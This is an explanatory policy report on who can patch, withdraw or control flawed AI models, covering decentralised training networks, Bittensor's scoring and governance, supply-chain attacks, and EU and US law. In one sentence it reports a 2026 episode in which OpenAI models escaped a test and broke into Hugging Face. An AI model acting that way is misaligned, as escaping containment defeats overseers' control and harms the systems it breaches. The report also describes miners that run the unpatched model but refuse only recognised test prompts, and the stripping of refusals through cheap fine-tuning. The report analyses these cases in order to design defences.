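If the contributors approve a refusal update, they have to train it inside the network, because nobody has the whole model. The software from Pluralis-8B suggests how the update could spread. Nodes with the same shard regularly averaged their weights, and at that run's pace they covered every weight in about five and a half hours. A node that missed two of three averaging rounds shut itself down. A node's owner couldn't easily keep the old version running unnoticed, and if extraction is impossible, no old copy exists outside the network.

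If the contributors reject the update, it protects nobody. A hospital that uses the model can't patch it alone, so it has to accept the network's decision or stop using the model. The hospital could filter the answers it receives, but that wouldn't protect other users or people harmed when someone exploits a flaw to misuse the model.

| | Downloaded open weights | Unextractable model |
|---|---|---|
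| Those in charge approve a patch | It reaches the operators who install it | It reaches every user |
| They reject it | Anyone with the skill can still patch their own copy | No user can get it |
| Somebody wants the old version | They keep the file | They need at least one willing holder of every shard |

The last row still allows a fork, in which nodes that refuse the patch run the old model as a rival network. If half the nodes in the five-holder network refuse, the survival formula gives a 53% chance that together they hold every old shard and could do this. Scrambling protects against theft by a small group, but it would not reliably stop a fork by half the owners.

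### Whether openness and shared control lower the risk

Long concludes that Protocol Learning would reduce total risk despite the No-Off Problem. One reason he gives is that companies would have less reason to race one another if a shared network could train larger models than any of them could. No shared network is close to doing that yet. On paper, the machines that trained Pluralis-8B had about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any technique that a decentralised project invents.

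Long also hopes to spread power more widely. Smaller countries could contribute computing and own part of a model instead of depending on a foreign supplier. Kryś and colleagues see this as a potential benefit, and the European reaction to the Fable 5 shutdown suggests that people would want it. But contributors with more computing would have more influence, so a few large ones might control the decisions.

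He argues for shared control on the grounds that nobody could strip out a model's safeguards alone. This is an advantage over open weights, but it depends on no participant being able to extract the whole model, and users could still jailbreak it. The contributors might also vote against an update to the model's refusals if it would lose them customers, and the people the model could harm would have no vote unless they were also contributors.

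Finally, Long argues that everyone would know the training data, the methods and any later changes, which would remove the risk of hidden flaws. Publishing the data would help investigators, but it doesn't reveal everything a model will do, and a few poisoned documents are easy to miss among billions. The weights would also be less open than those of a downloadable model. Long and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety tests and could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model together and enforce rules on its use, but for a misuse flaw that would mean asking people who earn money from the model to restrict what they sell.

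## Token-paid model markets: who sets the rules and who gets paid

In Long's proposal, the people who decide on a patch also earn money from the model. Bittensor, a live network, pays strangers (called miners) in tokens to run AI models, but they don't vote on patches. Each miner runs whatever earns the most, so a refusal update will spread only if the people who control the scoring make it profitable.

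### How an answer becomes a payment

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets. Each subnet pays for one kind of work, such as answering questions, translating text or storing files. They all use the same blockchain, a public ledger that records scores and pays out tokens. The main token is TAO, and each subnet also has its own token, which people can trade for TAO.

Whoever creates a subnet becomes its owner and writes its rules, which cover what miners must do, how validators test them and how answers are scored. Taostats' *Incentive Mechanisms* explains that these rules are ordinary code, usually published on GitHub, that runs outside the blockchain. The blockchain stores the resulting scores but not the criteria for a good answer.

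In a subnet that sells inference, a miner loads a model onto its graphics cards and waits for prompts. According to Taostats' *Miner (Architecture)*, all prompts arrive through validators, because a miner has no reason to work for anyone who can't score it. Validators grade the answers and regularly submit a score for each miner to the blockchain.

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes how the chain's software then combines the scores. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, as votes do on Solana. For each miner, the software finds the stake-weighted median, trims scores that deviate from it, and pays miners in proportion to the result. Validators earn more if their scores are close to the median. Suppose validators with 60% of the stake give a miner 0.80 and the other 40% give it 0.30. The median is 0.80, and the second group earns less for disagreeing, even if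 it tested the miner more carefully.

Bittensor's *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms* puts the default payment period at 360 blocks, or 72 minutes at 12 seconds per block. A subnet's owner can lengthen it to as much as a week. By default, miners and validators each get about 41% of the subnet's new tokens and the owner gets 18%. Since an upgrade in October 2026, owners have been able to change this split once a week, but Bittensor guarantees miners at least 33%.

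### Who can change the model, the scoring and the chain

| What changes | Who can change it | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The model a miner runs | The miner | The miner loads different weights |
| The official scoring code | The subnet owner | Validators install it |
| The scores that determine pay | Validators with most of the stake | The chain combines their scores at the end of the period |
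| Owner-settable parameters | The subnet owner | The chain applies the new value |
| Restricted parameters and the chain's software | Three keyholders | The ledger's nodes adopt the change automatically |

None of the settings in Bittensor's *Hyperparameters* specifies a model. A subnet owner can change settings such as the payment period, the number of places available and how long newcomers keep their place, but can't enter the digest of a patched model and have the chain enforce its use. The owner has to write that requirement into the scoring code, and validators have to check it with methods like those used in peer-to-peer networks.

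To help get new scoring code into use, an owner can raise the minimum version number for score submissions, and the chain then rejects scores with an older number. Bittensor's *Subnet Configuration (Hyperparameters)* describes this as a way to prevent mistakes and "not a security feature". It catches validators who forgot to update, but a validator who dislikes the new tests can keep the old code and change the number it sends.

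Subnet ownership can also change hands. An upgrade in July 2026 let people compete for a subnet by locking up its tokens (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*). Locking tokens builds up a score called conviction, and a challenger with enough conviction can take over a subnet that is more than a year old. Since August, a single challenger has needed conviction equal to 18% of the eligible tokens (Bittensor, *Releases*).

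In principle, people who wanted a patch could buy a subnet whose owner refused to require it. But with a permanent lock, conviction approaches the locked amount slowly:

conviction after t days = locked tokens × (1 − e^(−t/43))

The 43-day figure uses July's rate, which the keyholders can change. A challenger who locked 25% of the tokens would need about 55 days to reach 18%, and would still have to beat the owner, whose locks count in full immediately. That is too slow for an urgent fix. Someone trying to remove refusal tests could use the same route.

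### Three keys and a planned referendum

In July 2026, Bittensor's *Governance* documentation said that upgrades and other privileged changes to the chain went through an account called sudo. Keyholders at the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, controlled the account jointly with three keys and called themselves the Triumvirate. There was no on-chain voting, and the developers had removed the code for an earlier senate of the largest stakeholders.

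This arrangement allows urgent repairs to the ledger to be made quickly. Bitcoin and Solana depend on many operators installing an update, but Bittensor's nodes can take their new rules from the chain. Arbos told node operators that they didn't need to install anything to keep up with the July upgrade. Once the keyholders have signed, an upgrade can reach the whole ledger at once, much as Anthropic's classifier reached every user of Fable 5. However, a ledger upgrade doesn't change the models on miners' machines.

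The planned replacement has two stages. A group of up to 20 selected people can submit proposals, and the three keyholders have seven days to vote. If two keyholders approve, the proposal goes to at most 32 voters for review, made up of 16 leading subnet owners and 16 large stakeholders. Someone in both groups gets only one vote.

The review normally lasts 24 hours. If at least 75% of the voters approve, the change takes effect at the next block. If at least 51% object, the change is cancelled. Fewer objections can extend the delay to two days, but the change still goes ahead unless objections reach 51%. With all 32 seats filled by different people, 24 approvals would speed up a proposal and 17 objections would cancel it.

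This design suits an emergency fix fairly well, because voters who are asleep or uninterested don't block it. It protects less well against a bad change, because 17 people would have to understand the proposal and object within a day or two. Publishing a security fix for a vote could also give attackers time to study it, unless the keyholders arranged the 24 approvals privately beforehand.

The system doesn't appear to have gone live. In June, a preview version of Bittensor's *Governance* said it would be running from the 24th. But Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on 3 August, still warned that the main network didn't have it. A few weeks later, the release notes in Rao Foundation's *RaoFoundation/subtensor v452* asked each member of the Triumvirate to sign a proposed upgrade. Bittensor's release list runs to version 481, in October, and includes no governance system, released or upcoming.

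The second stage will have no effect until both groups of voters have members, and a large stakeholder has to build up about 30 days of records before becoming eligible. The three keyholders could therefore keep sole control for a while after the referendum software starts running.

### A poisoned update and a halted ledger

Bittensor's maintainers have already used emergency control once, after an attacker stole about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million. The theft began with a software update. Manifold, a company that helped contain it, describes the incident in *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024).

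On 22 May 2024 someone used leaked login details to upload a fake version 6.12.2 of Bittensor's Python software to PyPI before the developers released the real one. The fake differed in only one file, which handled users' wallets. When a user unlocked a wallet, the altered code sent the private keys to a web address that closely resembled the foundation's.

The developers tried to publish the real 6.12.2 that evening. Their release process ran no automated checks before publishing, and Manifold suspects that a long chain upgrade at the time hid the upload's error message. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that anyone who downloaded the package between 22 and 29 May and used it for certain transfers or staking operations was probably exposed. The thief waited until July to use the stolen keys.

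| Time on 2 July 2024 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:06 | Tokens start leaving victims' wallets |
| 19:20 | The thief starts moving tokens to Ethereum through a bridge, a service that links two blockchains |
| 19:26 | The foundation notices unusual transfers |
| 19:31 | Manifold and its partners shut the bridge |
| 19:41 | The foundation halts transactions |

The foundation stopped the ledger 35 minutes after the first transfer and 15 minutes after noticing it. It put the chain's validators, which maintain the ledger and are separate from those that score miners, behind a firewall so that other nodes couldn't connect. CryptoSlate's *Bittensor proposes burning 10% supply to stabilize TAO following $8 million exploit* reports that the network kept producing blocks but processed no transactions. Two days later, the foundation was still reviewing its code and had not resumed normal operations.

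The foundation apparently controlled enough of the ledger's nodes to stop the chain alone, since a network run by hundreds of independent parties could not have stopped so quickly. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* reports a later plan to spread those nodes across several organisations to make the chain harder to shut down. That would protect users if the foundation abused its power, but it might also let the next theft continue for longer.

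Halting the ledger does not necessarily stop inference, because miners run models on their own machines and validators send prompts to them directly. Miners may stop if they expect the halt to interrupt their pay for long, but nothing forces them to. Those with customers outside Bittensor have less reason to stop.

Halting the ledger could delay a model patch. Validators submit scores as transactions, so during a freeze like the one in 2024 they couldn't lower the scores of miners who stayed on the flawed version. If a miner's model started giving out dangerous instructions, the maintainers would do better to leave the ledger running and get validators to change their scoring.

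### When the update is the attack

Bittensor's users followed the usual security advice and installed the current version from the official registry, but the update gave a thief their keys.

In 2026, a larger attack of the same kind hit LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models. PyPI (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions during the attack, an average of almost 800 a minute. The first of 13 reports arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the project 1 hour and 12 minutes later. The response was much faster than in the Bittensor attack, where nearly six weeks passed between the upload and the thefts that exposed it.

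Miners therefore have a good reason not to install every update immediately. Waiting a few days would have avoided the LiteLLM versions, but the same delay would leave a real safety flaw unpatched. An urgent message from a network's maintainers doesn't prove that an update is safe, because an attacker who has stolen their login details may be able to send one too.

Bittensor now has better protection for upgrades to the chain itself. An automated system builds the new software and gives half the approval, and the Triumvirate gives the other half. Before signing, each keyholder can rebuild the software from the public source code and compare the two copies byte for byte. The Rao Foundation recommends this because a quicker check still relies on the published file. A miner can't check a patched model the same way, since rebuilding the weights would mean repeating the training. The miner can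 compare the file's digest with one the developer has published somewhere else. A match shows that nobody has swapped the file, but not that the patch works.

### When a refusal costs money

Suppose a subnet sells answers to general questions. Its validators grade each answer from 0 to 1, and miners running the current model average 0.80. The developer then releases a refusal update, and the patched model refuses 2% of the prompts that validators use for scoring. They give each refusal zero. If the model would have averaged 0.80 on those prompts too, its new score is:

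0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784

If pay is proportional to the score, a miner who installs the patch earns 2% less than one who doesn't. Mining margins can be thin, and a miner who spends 90% of its income on electricity and hardware would lose a fifth of its profit. Owners can also write scoring code that pays the top miners far more than the rest, and in a full subnet a weak miner may lose its place to a newcomer. Under rules like those, a score gap of 0.016 could cost a miner most of its income.

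Some of those zeros may be fair, because a patched model that refuses to explain how to repair a lock has become less useful to customers. A zero for refusing to write ransomware, though, penalises the behaviour that the patch is supposed to produce. Removing harmful prompts from the ordinary score would end that penalty, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to install the patch.

### Tests that pay for refusing

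The subnet could give miners that reason by adding harmful requests and rewarding refusals. Suppose these refusal tests make up 10% of the score. The patched model refuses all of them and gets 1.0, while the unpatched one gets 0.2. The totals are:

patched: 0.9 × 0.784 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.806

unpatched: 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The patched miner now leads by about 0.066. The tests could count for much less and still work. If they make up a share w of the score, the patched model comes out ahead when:

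w × (1.0 − 0.2) > (1 − w) × (0.80 − 0.784)

This holds for any w above about 0.02, so in this example refusal tests worth just over 2% of the score would cancel the penalty. An owner would probably want a larger share, because installing the patch also takes miners time and some have customers who dislike refusals.

The subnet owner would have to add the tests to the official code, and validators with most of the stake would have to run them. If only a minority did, their scores would differ from the median and they would earn less. Some validators copy other validators' scores instead of testing miners, which Taostats calls the most common failure. They would follow whichever group was larger, slowing adoption at first and speeding it up once most of the stake had moved.

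A few large validators may be enough to start an emergency patch. In data from March 2023 to February 2025, Lui and Sun found that the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake in the median Bittensor subnet. In more than half of the 64 subnets, under 1% of wallets held a majority. They treat this as a serious weakness because so few people could collude to control the rewards. It would also make a patch easier to coordinate if those people wanted one. The day after their data ends, a major upgrade changed how Bittensor values subnets, so the current concentration may be different.

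A subnet's owner, validators and miners might not want refusal tests. Since July, a subnet's share of new TAO has depended on the market price of its token. If customers come to a subnet because its models refuse very little, the tests could lower demand and reduce income for all three groups.

Scores may also affect pay less than the example assumes. Lui and Sun found that miners' rewards had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 with their trust scores, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake. They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. But the trust score measures answer quality only indirectly, through agreement among validators, and successful miners may have large stakes because they kept their past earnings. The figures are a reason to test a new scoring rule on a small scale, but not evidence that it would fail.

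### How miners could target the tests

Bittensor warns subnet owners that miners will relentlessly optimise for the score. A miner could keep running the unpatched model on ordinary prompts and refuse only prompts it recognises as tests.

| Hypothetical miner | Ordinary prompts | Refusal tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 0.784 | 1.0 | 0.806 |
| Unpatched | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Unpatched, but refuses every test it is sent | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.82 |

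The cheating miner earns the most, and it can do so without recognising every test. If it recognises a share q of them and scores 0.2 on the rest, its total is 0.74 + 0.08q, which exceeds the honest miner's total when q is above 0.82. A fixed list of 500 dangerous prompts would soon fail as a test, because miners could save the prompts and check new requests against them.

Bittensor advises owners to vary the inputs, let validators supply random seeds, and include real users' queries in the scoring. All three would help here. Validators could generate new wordings for each round and mix them with customers' requests. A miner that couldn't tell the two apart would have to refuse dangerous requests from customers as well, which is the purpose of the patch.

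The tests also need harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, like those in PatchBench. Suppose half of the refusal tests are harmless lookalikes. A miner with a crude filter that refuses anything suspicious scores 1.0 on the harmful half and 0 on the harmless half, so its total falls from 0.82 to 0.77. An unpatched miner that answers all the lookalikes scores 0.78. A patched miner that answers 90% of them scores 0.801, the highest of the three.

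Keeping the tests secret is harder because Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)* calls for owners to publish scoring code that anyone can run and to avoid private servers that decide the results. This is meant to stop owners from favouring particular miners, but it also lets miners practise for the tests. One compromise is to publish the program that generates the tests but choose its random seed only when a round begins. A miner could still train on millions of examples from the same program. That would be a success if it learned to refuse the whole range of harmful requests, so the range must be wide enough to include requests the developer hasn't thought of.

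Owners should expect to update the tests repeatedly, as Bittensor advises for scoring in general. Validators holding most of the stake must install each revision, so a subnet with slow validators will keep paying miners based on old tests they have already learned to pass.

### Cutting off a subnet's pay

If an owner won't change the rules, validators can stop paying the subnet's miners by giving the whole score to the owner's key. The chain then destroys the tokens the miners would have earned instead of paying them to the owner. The draft code describes this as the established way to punish harmful subnets. Once validators with enough stake take part, the others have to follow or lose income.

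The same draft tells owners not to enable or profit from harmful or criminal activity, such as malware, botnets and child sexual abuse material. A model that readily wrote malware could fall under that rule. But the code is unofficial, its reporting channel was still undecided in March 2026, and most of it concerns scams and unfair rewards. It also tells validators to warn an owner first, except in rare emergencies.

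Crucible Labs, a company that runs validators, has published a policy for when miners exploit a flaw in the scoring. It expects the subnet's owner to investigate, announce the problem and pause new registrations. While registration is paused, nobody in the subnet earns anything, including the owner and the validators. If the owner refuses, Crucible says it will probably withdraw its scores. A safety flaw could justify the same steps, though a complete pause would also stop payments to miners who have already installed the fix.

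Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled* describes a separate switch that lets the Triumvirate cut off a subnet's share of new TAO. Miners and validators lose no income directly, because they still receive the subnet's own token. But new TAO no longer supports that token's price, so their earnings may gradually lose value.

A dispute over control of payments became public in April 2026, when Covenant AI, which ran three subnets, left Bittensor and accused the co-founder Jacob Steeves of "decentralization theatre". Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said Steeves had suspended payments to the company's subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves said he couldn't suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens, as any holder could. Steeves didn't respond to Dare's claim that he effectively controlled the three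 keys.

The next month, Steeves announced that the network would begin blocking payments to "bad-actor" subnets, case by case. According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week*, he presented this as a stopgap until the new governance system arrived. His four criteria covered abandoned subnets and several ways of collecting tokens without doing useful work, but none concerned what a model produces.

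The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because Steeves may need the other keyholders' signatures. But they make it hard to argue that nobody can interfere with a subnet. The maintainers can put financial pressure on a subnet that serves a dangerous model, though they can't delete the model, and an owner with paying customers could move the miners to another network.

### Markets with different rules

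Cocoon also pays machine owners in cryptocurrency, but its team controls the model directly and can replace a flawed version by changing the list of approved hashes. A Bittensor owner has to persuade validators to run new tests, then wait for miners to respond to the scores. Cocoon's method is faster and harder for a machine owner to evade, but it leaves customers dependent on one team's judgement, which many of Bittensor's supporters are trying to avoid.

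Bittensor's subnets also differ from one another because each owner writes the rules. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Incentive Mechanism* describes a subnet that runs programming competitions, beginning with one on compressing matrices. Miners submit code, and the subnet publishes the solutions so that competitors can improve on them in the next round. A fix can spread quickly there because everyone can copy the corrected code. A contest could also require entries to pass a safety test.

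Chutes, subnet 64, is closer to an ordinary inference service. Victor reports in *Bittensor Ecosystem Highlights of the Week* that it makes more than 60 open-source models available inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. No single developer controls which of these models a customer uses. If Chutes replaced one model with a version that refused to write attack code, a customer who wanted the code could try the others. Refusal tests would have to cover the whole catalogue to make much difference, and each model would need a patched version that could pass them.

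## Whom the law can order to fix or withdraw a model

A subnet owner who earns money from a model that rarely refuses requests can ignore a developer's patch more easily than a court order. Legal orders matter most where nobody gains by installing a fix. But an order only helps if its recipient can carry it out, and the party the law names often can't change the version people are running.

### The original developer

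The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. Foreign companies can be providers, and offering a model for download can count as putting it on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations.

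Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties. This saves small developers a lot of paperwork, but it also removes a duty that could have led providers to tell the makers of other products about a known weakness.

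Open-source models lose this exemption if they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must assess and mitigate risks to the EU as a whole, which is the closest these rules come to requiring a patch. Providers must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces the text).

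The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A researcher who shows that a jailbreak works has usually caused none of these, so the developer may have nothing to report until someone uses it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act covered the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, but warn that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. OpenAI told the AI Office about the July episode.

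Several of the EU's rules on fixing or withdrawing software have yet to take effect.

| Date | EU rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
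| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for software marketed after that date |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models marketed before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including security updates |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices |

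### What a recall order could achieve

The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting promises binding. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers also have procedural rights, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* traces to the EU's general rules on product safety checks.

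A company that runs its own model could obey a recall order within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model could delete its download page, switch off its own hosted version, publish a patch and warn everyone it can reach, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines.

The Act doesn't specify whether that would be enough. It defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from its deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it, and withdrawing one as keeping it from reaching the market. It defines neither term for models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the July 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged. Deployers are people and organisations that use a system professionally, so a hobbyist with the weights on a laptop isn't one. A regulator might reasonably accept deletion and a public warning as a recall,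 but the hobbyist's copy would still work.

Copyright licences don't give developers reliable control over a published model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. According to the paper, the EU's voluntary code of practice focuses on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on open-weight models, because developers can hardly monitor a model once it is published.

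Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, further training by the original provider never creates a new model. A patched version is therefore legally the same model, and the developer can't escape its duties by renaming it.

### Companies that modify a model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they only have to document the change. The guidelines aren't binding on the EU's Court of Justice.

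Almost nobody who fine-tunes a model uses enough compute to reach the threshold for duties under these rules. If a model cost $100 million to train and the fine-tuning cost $10,000, the fine-tuning used roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute, assuming that cost and compute rise together. Removing a model's refusals on a rented graphics card uses far less than that. The threshold protects students and small companies from duties they couldn't meet, but it also leaves the maker of a dangerous derivative with usually no duties under these rules.

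The Act imposes much stricter duties on a company that turns a model into a high-risk system. Suppose a firm adapts an open-weight model into an assistant that recommends drug doses, and the product counts as a regulated medical device. If the firm finds that the assistant breaks the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform the clinics using it. The firm can do this far more easily than the base model's developer because it knows its customers. For medical devices, this duty starts in August 2028, although medical-device law already has its own recall rules.

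The firm may need help from the model's developer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the maker needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. On its face, this means an open-weight developer must have such an agreement even with firms that downloaded its model without its knowledge.

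The threat of compensation claims may push manufacturers to fix flaws sooner than the high-risk rules do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. If an injury results from the lack of a safety update that was within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that its software was safe when sold. It isn't liable merely because a customer failed to install an update it had supplied. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product. The dose assistant's maker would therefore have a good reason to watch for flaws in a model it got for free.

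### Security updates and open-source stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, and it is much closer to the patching system that PHP's maintainers use. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. TechTarget notes that they don't have to report ordinary bugs or flaws patched before anyone exploited them.

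From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to supply free security updates, normally for at least five years, and publish a contact address for reporting flaws. That should help people who find flaws, since more than a third of the AI companies Piao and colleagues examined had no such channel. Customers will generally still be free not to install the updates.

Volunteers who contribute code have no duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. An organisation that supports an open-source project over the long term may count as an open-source software steward if companies use the software commercially. The PHP Foundation looks like one. A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). The Linux Foundation's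 *How OSPOs Are Preparing Organizations for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* has a checklist that adds cooperation with authorities and corrective action. Stewards' reporting duty began in September and their other duties start in December 2027, according to Sorena's *FAQ item index*. Stewards don't face fines for breaching these duties.

It is unclear how far the Act's duties apply to model weights. The law firm BCLP quotes the Act's definition of software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and weights are numbers that code reads. A pickle file that runs hidden commands fits the definition much better, and a finished application with a model inside it is a product whatever its parts are. The duties also concern attacks on the product and its users, such as a tampered coding model that plants vulnerabilities in a customer's software. They probably don't cover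 a model that gives users instructions for attacking somebody else.

### Registries and tools that make intimate images

In the EU, a registry such as Hugging Face is a hosting service under the Digital Services Act. It must let people report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows about such content and doesn't act quickly. A registry can remove a file within minutes of receiving an order. But a flawed model usually isn't illegal, so most removals depend on the registry's own policy.

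In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to ban marketing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general system if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. The safeguards have to prevent the output reliably and correct misuse that people observe or report. The regulation's introduction lists refusal training and output filters among the possible measures. For this one kind of misuse, EU law can therefore make a refusal update a condition of staying on the market.

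The image-editing demos that AI Forensics examined would have trouble meeting that standard, because most of the models it tested undressed a person on a plain request. A demo with a web page and a model behind it is clearly an AI system, and the registry can switch it off. Bare weights are a harder case, because the Act treats a model as one component of a system. Under the regulation, corrective measures should also be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source, so a developer who can't recall a file will probably have to do less than a company with a website.

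A lot may depend on the phrase "significant technical modification". If removing a model's refusals counts as one, the original developer isn't responsible for the altered copies. The removal was easy to call significant when it took expertise, but a court might decide otherwise now that anyone can do it with free software.

The American law on this subject, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers intimate images but not the models that generate them. The Act makes it a crime, subject to some conditions, to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an AI-made one. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. Platforms can comply because each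 image has a known location and a digital fingerprint. Removing an image doesn't prevent a user from privately generating another with the same model.

### Commercial hosts and American export controls

A commercial host could carry out most orders to fix or withdraw a model, but when it serves someone else's model, the Commission's recall power targets the developer. National authorities can act against the host's own AI system if that system presents a risk, and the AI Office takes over mainly when the same company or group made both the system and the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should pay more attention to the firms that provide access. That seems right for flaws a host can fix, because an order to a few large hosts would protect more users than an order to a developer who has already released the model file.

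In June 2026, the United States acted against a model's host using export controls, which normally restrict sending sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The order that led to the Fable 5 shutdown treated a foreign person's access to a hosted model as an export. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented". Treating access as an export is legally difficult because customers of a hosted model receive answers, while the weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department had advised cloud companies that letting a foreign customer use software remotely is not, by itself, an export of that software.

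Published weights do cross borders, but export rules generally don't apply to technology or software that anyone can freely obtain. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it left out published ones. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The government's latest rule, from November 2026, concerns chips and remote access to computing power (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*).

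An export rule could require developers to get a licence before publishing a model. An article in Just Security objects that developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Export control is also weak as a way to fix flaws because it sorts users by nationality, although a flawed model is as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal as in those of a foreign one.

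Congress is considering broader powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would all let the federal government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, the only point at which a ban can keep weights private. If the government blocked a model that people had already downloaded, it would face the same problem as the Commission. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. That could discourage careless releases, but for open weights Congress would have to decide whether a developer is liable for harm caused by a copy that a stranger has altered.

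### Networks and the Tornado Cash cases

An order to a network's foundation is useful if the foundation still has some control over the network. Cocoon's team can change the list of approved models, and Bittensor's three keyholders can cut off a subnet's share of new tokens. If all such powers have passed to the participants, it isn't clear whom a court should order to act.

Courts have faced this question with Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool many people's cryptocurrency so outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change the main programs. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. GitHub temporarily removed the code and the main website went offline, but the programs kept running on Ethereum.

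Six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash sued over the Treasury's sanctions on it, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block property in which foreigners have an interest. The court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs weren't property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The court left updating the law to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

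The software's developers fared much worse. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The court rejected the defence that he had merely written a tool, and held him responsible for a design with no effective barrier to criminal use, a ruling he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Prosecutors had stressed that Storm and his partners ran a website through which most people used the programs, and that they profited from the service.

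Two weeks after that verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that prosecutors would not bring new charges for one licensing offence over software that is truly decentralised and whose makers never control users' money.

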